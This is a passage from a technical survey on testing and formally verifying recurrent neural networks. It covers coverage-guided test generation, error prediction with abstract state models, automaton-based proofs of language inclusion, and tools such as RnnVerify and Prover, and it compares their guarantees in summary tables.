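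Two tests that differ from the seed in the same direction score −1, and two that differ in opposite directions score 0. The score can't exceed 0, because the double sum is the squared length of a sum of unit vectors, although Huang and colleagues give the range as −1 to 1. The score also doesn't depend on the size of the changes, so whether the tests remain realistic has to be checked separately.

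When Huang and colleagues used seeds from only one class, high coverage was hard to reach even with thousands of tests. This supports using coverage to measure how varied a test set is, but a varied test set may still miss important faults.

### The same search with and without guidance

Guo and colleagues come closest to a fair control. They adapted the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an input in the direction that most increases the network's error. They ran it both alone and with coverage as a second aim, using the same inputs each time. For text, they changed only one word or character, which kept distortion roughly equal.

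In the table, a higher number means a worse result for the network. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text.

| Network and measure | Original inputs | FGSM alone | With neuron coverage | With hidden state coverage | With cell state coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, perplexity | 150.46 | 240.07 | 241.23 | 256.91 | 256.91 |
| Spell checker, word errors | 5.63 | 7.19 | 6.99 | 7.46 | 7.14 |
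| Speech recogniser, word errors | 5.50 | 6.65 | 6.70 | 6.75 | 6.80 |

Both kinds of state coverage increased the language model's perplexity by a further 7%. For the spell checker, only hidden state coverage helped. The speech recogniser did worse on 90% of the altered recordings with or without guidance. Its test set had only 20 recordings, so an increase of 0.10 to 0.15 in the average means two or three more errors. Guo and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between repetitions, and differences this small could be due to chance.

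RNN-Test also evaluated coverage as the only aim. On the spell checker, cell state coverage alone raised the error score to 8.00, the highest of any method tested. On the speech recogniser, hidden state coverage scored 5.65 and cell state coverage 5.35, close to the 5.50 for unaltered recordings. Random noise also scored 5.35. Coverage guidance therefore seems to help on some tasks but not others. These results may not apply to a grid, because they come from RNN-Test's own coverage measures, which provide a direction for changing the input.

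Guo and colleagues found only weak positive or even negative correlations between a test set's coverage score and how much damage the tests did, though they don't report the coefficients. For the same number of inputs, the coverage values of different methods were mostly within 5% of each other, which left little variation in coverage to correlate with damage.

Comparisons between whole tools are less informative. RNN-Test produced misclassified versions of 69.6% of 500 seed digits with hidden state coverage and 55.8% with cell state coverage. testRNN's 63 errors made up 3.15% of all its tests, and would amount to 12.6% of 500 seeds even if each came from a different seed. The two tools also tested different networks. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepStellar found thousands of adversarial inputs from 100 seeds in six hours, but many of these may have the same cause.

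Developers also want to know whether the faults help them improve the network. Guo and colleagues added 82.5 KB of adversarial text to the language model's 5.1 MB of training data. After retraining, perplexity fell by 12.6% on the test set but by only 1.2% on the validation set. They had made their adversarial inputs by changing single words in test sentences. If the added text also came from test sentences, the network was trained on near copies of its test data, which may explain the gap. Retraining with adversarial versions of training sentences would avoid this problem.

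### The dispute over neuron coverage

According to Golshanrad and Faghih, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) found no strong or positive correlation between increasing neuron coverage and finding more defects. Golshanrad and Faghih reply that they have statistically proven a relationship between their own coverage criteria and the network's error rate.

Their evidence comes from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. The test compares the share of numbers in each set that are at or below a value x. D is the largest difference between the two shares at any x, and a large D makes it unlikely that the sets come from the same distribution.

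For each criterion, Golshanrad and Faghih made 1,000 test sets of 1,000 randomly altered inputs. They calculated the network's accuracy on each whole set and on the part of it that reached the area the criterion describes, such as new final states. They then compared the two distributions of accuracy. With five networks and two ways of building the abstract model, each criterion had ten comparisons:

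| Criterion | Significant differences out of ten |
| --- | --- |
| New final state | 10 |
| Basic label and final state | 10 |
| Weighted basic label and final state | 10 |
| Basic transition (DeepStellar) | 10 |
| Weighted transition (DeepStellar) | 10 |
| Out-of-boundary final state | 9 |
| States outside the training area (DeepStellar) | 9 |
| Basic final state | 6 |
| Basic state (DeepStellar) | 5 |
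| Weighted label and final state | 4 |
| Weighted state (DeepStellar) | 2 |

Basic state coverage, which guided DeepCruiser's 12-hour runs, gave significant results in only half of its comparisons. In their discussion, Golshanrad and Faghih list basic final state coverage among the consistently significant criteria and out-of-boundary coverage among the mixed ones, but their results show the reverse.

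A difference can be significant even if the criterion is unrelated to errors, because accuracy varies more in small samples. Suppose a network classifies every input correctly with probability 0.9, whichever states it visits. The standard deviation of its accuracy is about 0.9 percentage points on 1,000 inputs and about 4.2 on a subset of 50. The average accuracy is the same in both cases, but the wider spread alone gives a D of about 0.31. With 1,000 test sets, any D above roughly 0.06 is significant. Even subsets of 500 inputs would give a significant D, of about 0.08. Golshanrad and Faghih don't describe any correction for this.

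The test also does not indicate the direction of a difference. Inputs that end in a familiar cluster with a familiar label are probably easier than average, so a significant result for basic label and final state coverage may mean that the covered area contains fewer errors. In that case, testers should look for faults elsewhere.

The reply therefore doesn't address the objection, which was about whether test sets with higher coverage find more defects. Golshanrad and Faghih had calculated coverage and accuracy for every test set, and all the sets were the same size, so they could have used the same data to check whether sets with higher coverage contained more errors, after adjusting for the strength of the changes. The objection doesn't settle the matter for abstract state models either, because Harel-Canada and colleagues studied a different measure.

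### Predicting errors while the network runs

An abstract state model can be useful even if raising its coverage doesn't help testers find faults. Such models can be used to detect attacks, to analyse robustness and, as in RNNRepair (2021), to help repair networks. Golshanrad and Faghih use theirs to predict whether the network's answer to each new input is wrong.

The method runs the network on the input, follows its path through the clusters and calculates six features. A decision tree uses these features to estimate the probability of an error, having been trained on inputs where the network was known to be right or wrong. The table shows how much each feature contributed to the tree's decisions.

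| Feature | Importance |
| --- | --- |
| Share of training runs ending in the same cluster that had the same label | 0.777 |
| Number of such runs with the same label | 0.134 |
| Number of transitions never seen in training | 0.050 |
| Average probability of the transitions | 0.019 |
| Number of new states | 0.013 |
| Probability of the whole path | 0.006 |

Suppose 100 training runs ended in a cluster, 95 with the label "yes" and five with the label "stop". If a new command ends there and the network labels it "stop", the first feature is 0.05, which suggests a mistake. New states and new transitions, the kind of novelty that boundary coverage rewards, together account for only about 6% of the total importance. Their share could be larger if the other features were removed, since several features may carry the same information.

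Golshanrad and Faghih measure the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the tree rates a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Data | Network | AUC with DeepStellar's grid | AUC with DeepCover's clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | LSTM | 0.83 | 0.92 |
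| Handwritten digits | Elman | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits | GRU | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Spoken commands | LSTM | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Spoken commands | GRU | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The clusters did better than the grid in all five cases. The experiments lack a comparison with the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. A cluster with mixed labels probably lies where this confidence is low, so confidence alone might predict the same errors without an abstract model.

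A tree with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a network makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, and the tree flags 80% of the mistakes and 15% of the correct answers, which is plausible for an AUC of about 0.9. It then flags 40 mistakes and about 140 correct answers, so more than three in four alarms are false. This may be acceptable if the system only asks the user to repeat a command, but less so if each alarm stops a voice-controlled wheelchair, one of the applications Golshanrad and Faghih have in mind.

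## Can the statistical bound be replaced by a proof?

A random test leaves open how the network R treats words outside the sample. A proof has to cover all of them, and a proof that uses an automaton H needs two inclusions:

L(R) ⊆ L(H) ⊆ L(A).

A model checker can establish the second one exactly. L* and clustering can't guarantee the first, so H has to be built from the network's weights, using bounds that hold for every state vector.

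### Covering the state space with cells

We divide the state space into finitely many cells that together contain every vector the network can reach. Each cell becomes a state of H, and the cell containing h₀ is the start state. A cell is accepting if the decision function f accepts at least one vector in it.

For each cell C and symbol x, we compute a region guaranteed to contain g(h, x) for every h in C. We then add a transition on x from C to every cell that this region touches. Several transitions can leave a cell on the same symbol, so H is usually nondeterministic. H accepts a word if at least one path for that word ends in an accepting cell.

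We prove by induction on word length that, for every word w, H has a path on w ending in the cell that contains R's vector after w. For the empty word, that cell is the start cell. Suppose the claim holds for w, and let h be R's vector and C its cell. On the next symbol x, the network moves to g(h, x), which lies in some cell D. The construction added a transition on x from C to D, so the path extends to wx. If R accepts w, the last cell on the path contains a vector that f accepts, so H accepts w. Therefore L(R) ⊆ L(H).

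The product construction still works when H is nondeterministic, as long as A is deterministic. For words that R must accept, the user builds H for the network with its accept and reject outputs swapped.

*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (2020) describes the general principle of predicate abstraction, which is that if the system of regions is safe, so is the original system. Omlin and Giles also use grid cells as states, but Weiss and colleagues point out that a single sample from each cell determines its transitions. The automata in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* link each state to a box of hidden vectors, but the boxes don't affect which words the automaton accepts. Neither method guarantees that L(R) ⊆ L(H).

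### An example with one tanh unit

Suppose a network reads file logs and should accept only those that leave the file open at the end. Its state is a single number,

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + u),

where u is 3 for o (open), −3 for c (close) and 0.2 for r (read). It starts at h₀ = −0.8 and accepts if the last value is above 0. Since tanh is increasing, the endpoints of a cell give its exact image.

We start with two cells, [−1, 0] and (0, 1]. From either cell, o leads to a value above 0.76 and c leads to a value below −0.76. A read (r) maps the upper cell into itself, but it maps the lower cell to the interval from −0.95 to 0.20, which overlaps both cells. H therefore accepts the one-symbol log r, which the specification forbids. The network's value after r is about −0.89, so the network rejects this log and the counterexample is spurious.

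Cutting the lower cell at −0.5 solves this:

| Cell | On o | On c | On r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, [−1, −0.5] (start) | High | Low | Low |
| Middle, (−0.5, 0] | High | Low | Low, Middle or High |
| High, (0, 1] | High | Low | High |

No path from the start reaches the Middle cell. The other two cells form a DFA that accepts exactly the logs that leave the file open, so the network never accepts any other log, however long.

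### Refinement may never end

To refine H after a spurious counterexample, the program follows the network's vectors along H's path and finds the cell where the vectors diverge from that path. It then splits that cell, and the result depends on where it makes the split.

In the example, a single cut anywhere between −0.76 and −0.21 finishes the proof, because a read can't take a value from below such a cut to above it. An obvious rule for choosing cuts doesn't reach this range. The rule separates the values from which a read really does lead above 0, which are those above −0.1. After this cut, a read can still lead from the lower cell to the new middle one, and a second read leads above 0, so the word r r is now a spurious counterexample. Applying the rule again gives cuts at about −0.15, −0.18 and −0.19, and each cut leaves a spurious counterexample with one more read. The cuts approach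 −0.20 without passing it, so this refinement never ends.

A better rule would help here, but no rule can work for every network. A rule that did would decide inclusion for all RNNs, which Bollig's theorem proves impossible.

### Why the cost grows with dimension

*Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022) illustrates interval boxes by dividing a two-dimensional space into 25 of them, with five intervals per axis. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the dimension, as it did for the grid of Omlin and Giles. A program can skip boxes that no path reaches, but even a single transition can lead to too many boxes to process. For example, if the image of one box spans two intervals on each of fifty axes, it touches 2⁵⁰ boxes.

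The bounds also get looser. Suppose two units always hold the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the next step uses their difference. The difference is always 0, but a box records only the range of each unit, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −2 to 2. H then has transitions that the network can't make, and these produce spurious counterexamples. Smaller cells reduce the error, but more of them are needed.

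An LSTM's memory can also grow by almost 1 at every step, so no finite set of bounded cells can cover it. Adding an unbounded outer cell completes the cover, but H can't distinguish between the counts that fall into that cell.

### Networks with finitely many states

If the network has few reachable state vectors, a program can list them all. The extraction method in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* makes each distinct vector a state of the automaton and follows every symbol from it. Once no symbol leads to a new vector, the automaton accepts exactly the same words as the network, L(H) = L(R), so every result about it holds for the network, including results about words that the network must accept.

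Quantisation, which restricts each number to a few values, can make a proof possible. Suppose the tanh network starts at −1 and rounds its state to −1, 0 or 1 after every step. An open sets the state to 1, a close sets it to −1, and a read leaves it unchanged. The search for reachable states finds two and ends after six evaluations of the update function.

The proof then covers only the rounded network, so the user has to deploy that version, which may be less accurate than the original. Fifty units with three values each still allow 3⁵⁰ vectors, about 7 × 10²³, so the search succeeds only if the network reaches very few of them. An ordinary network also has finite precision, but it usually has far too many states to list. Its rounding can also depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so an automaton that is exact for one machine may be slightly wrong for another.

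### Running the automaton in place of the network

The first inclusion is unnecessary if the automaton replaces the network. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) does this for networks that choose actions. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models an environment with known transition probabilities, in which the agent can't see the exact state. The network uses its memory of past observations to make up for this.

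Carr and colleagues insert a small autoencoder into the network to turn its hidden state into B numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, so there are at most 3^B memory states. They run the modified network in simulation, record how its memory changes, and build a finite-state controller from the records. Combining the controller with the POMDP gives a Markov chain, for which a model checker calculates either the expected cost or the probability of reaching the goal safely.

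In their small example, three locations look identical and the agent must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds with probability 1/3. With two memory states, it can go up and then down, which meets the requirement. When a controller fails, the procedure examines the controller's choices in the critical situations. If they are close to random, the network probably needs more training. If they are definite but wrong, the procedure gives the controller more memory.

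The largest test was a navigation task with 160,000 states. A controller with nine memory states had a 0.98 probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle, while an established POMDP solver ran out of memory. Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of the optimum, but their results include two larger gaps. The expected cost was 13.29 in one maze, about 10% worse than another solver's 12.04, and 5.91 on one grid, about 9% worse than that solver's 5.42.

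The guarantee covers the controller in the modelled environment. Errors in copying the network don't affect the guarantee, since the network no longer makes decisions, but errors in the model of the environment do. The user also gives up whatever the network does better than a machine with a few memory states. For classifiers, this may be no loss. The automata that Omlin and Giles extracted made far fewer mistakes on long words than the original networks.

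*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) separates proving that an extracted controller is correct from showing that it captures the trained model. The paper gives eight proofs about extracted controllers, including controllers for binary and decimal arithmetic on numbers of any length. The language model GPT-6 Astra generated the proofs, which show by induction that each controller matches its target algorithm at every step. The evidence that extraction has captured the trained model is weaker. For one graph, the evidence is that it stopped changing after 23 sampled runs.

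If the only requirement is L(R) ⊆ L(A), it is simpler to run A alongside the network and accept a word only if both accept it. The combined system satisfies the specification by construction, and the network still determines which permitted words are accepted. This doesn't explain or repair the network's errors, and it requires an automaton A that can process the actual input. No such automaton exists for a rule like "small amounts of noise don't change the transcript".

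### Verifying the weights directly

Other methods analyse the network's equations without an automaton. The oldest general one is unrolling, which Akintunde and colleagues introduced in 2019. For inputs of length T, the program makes T copies of the network and feeds each copy's state into the next. This produces an equivalent network without recurrence, which existing verifiers can check. But a network with 220 neurons becomes one with 4,400 at twenty steps, and checking can take time exponential in the number of neurons.

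Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid the copies with an inductive invariant, a statement that holds at the start and remains true after every step. The cut at −0.5 worked because "the value is at most −0.5" is an invariant as long as nobody opens the file. In their own example, a unit computes

hₜ = max(0, hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

from h₀ = 0, with inputs between −3 and 3. The invariant is hₜ ≤ 3t. It holds at the start, and each step adds at most 3. After five steps the value is at most 15, so an output of 16 is impossible.

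Their tool, RnnVerify, searches for bounds that grow linearly with time. It tries a looser bound if it can't prove the current one, and a tighter bound if the current one holds but doesn't imply the property. On a small network with 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool had not finished after 24 hours.

The main experiment used six speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons, with at most eight memory units per layer. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of 2,850 robustness queries, for sequences of 2 to 20 steps, and the rest were inconclusive. Each query asked only whether the runner-up label could overtake the correct one, so a proof doesn't rule out the network switching to one of the other 18 speakers, although Jacoby and colleagues count it as showing that the network is robust around the tested input.

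Convex relaxation replaces each nonlinear operation with linear upper and lower bounds and passes the resulting region through the network. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) develops this for LSTMs. Its tool, Prover, fits a plane to sampled points and then shifts it until it bounds the function everywhere, so the sampling doesn't weaken the proof. In one example, Prover has to prove that the correct output exceeds the wrong one. The first planes show only that the difference is at least −0.11, which is inconclusive. Prover then fits several planes for each operation and adjusts their mixture for this property, which raises the bound to 0.01 and completes the proof.

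Prover handled LSTMs with up to four layers of 256 units, but long sequences are harder because each step adds to the error. For a network with 32 units classifying handwritten digits, it certified 91% of images when they were split into four pieces and 63% when they were split into seven. For a network recognising single spoken words, Ryou and colleagues certified 46% of recordings against noise at −100 decibels, a hundred-thousandth of the recording's peak.

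Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, address the growing error by splitting the range of a unit's input. On each part, a ReLU is exactly linear and tanh has much tighter bounds. Splitting at every time step would create too many cases, so the method ranks the steps by their effect on the property and splits only at the highest-ranked ones.

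The methods above were tested mainly on robustness. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) checks temporal rules about sequences of vectors, such as "if the input keeps rising, the network chooses the second class". The tool computes a set containing all possible outputs and compares it with the rule. If the whole set complies, the rule is proved for that sequence length. Otherwise, the tool works backwards to look for an allowed input that causes the violation. This search follows only a limited sample of points, so failing to find such an input does not appear to rule one out.

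The tool also estimates how often a rule holds, which was 17.4% for the rule about rising inputs. This figure is the share of possible outputs, by volume, that satisfy the rule, and it can differ greatly from the share of inputs that do. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) for x between −9 and 1, and the rule requires an output above 0.5. Half of the output range satisfies the rule, but only 5% of the inputs do. Liang and colleagues tested five small networks with random weights. They leave sequences of unlimited length to future work.

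### What each method guarantees

| Method | Properties | Sequence length | Network size | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property-directed learning, Khmelnitsky and colleagues | inclusion in a regular language | any, sampled | LSTMs with hidden dimension up to 600 | real violation or PAC bound |
| Learning the violations, Mayr and colleagues | any rule a program can check on a word | any, sampled | no fixed limit; the method only runs the network | real violation or PAC bound |
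| Automaton from cells | inclusion in a regular language | all | one unit in the example above | proof, real violation or no result |
| Exact extraction | any property decidable on a DFA | all | few reachable state vectors | proof or real violation |
| Deployed controller, Carr and colleagues | temporal rules and expected cost in a known POMDP | unlimited | controllers with 2 to 16 memory states | exact for the controller, none for the network |
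| Unrolling, Akintunde and colleagues | linear constraints on inputs and outputs | fixed, short | small ReLU networks | proof or real violation |
| Invariants, Jacoby and colleagues | linear constraints; tested on robustness | 2 to 20 steps in the main test | about 220 neurons, ReLU | proof or no result |
| Convex relaxation, Ryou and colleagues | robustness around one input | fixed; 4 or 7 steps for images, about 15 for spoken digits | LSTMs up to 4 × 256 units | proof or no result |
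| Output sets, Liang and colleagues | temporal rules about vectors | 3 or 6 steps | up to 34 hidden neurons, ReLU | proof for that length if the output set complies, plus a sampled ratio |

The direct proofs concern real-valued inputs, usually in a small region around one recording or image. They don't establish whether a network accepts any forbidden word, regardless of length.

Recent work also covers recurrent networks that control a system. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) deals with temporal rules, *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) deals with the states such a system can reach, and *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with probabilistic guarantees.

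Much less verification work exists for state-space models, which are newer sequence models that compete with transformers and, like RNNs, carry a state from step to step. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) calls their formal verification "largely unexplored". It studies how hard it is to decide whether any input leads such a model to a given behaviour, including when the input length is limited. This is the same kind of question as whether an RNN accepts any forbidden word, but the paper's results do not verify a trained model.
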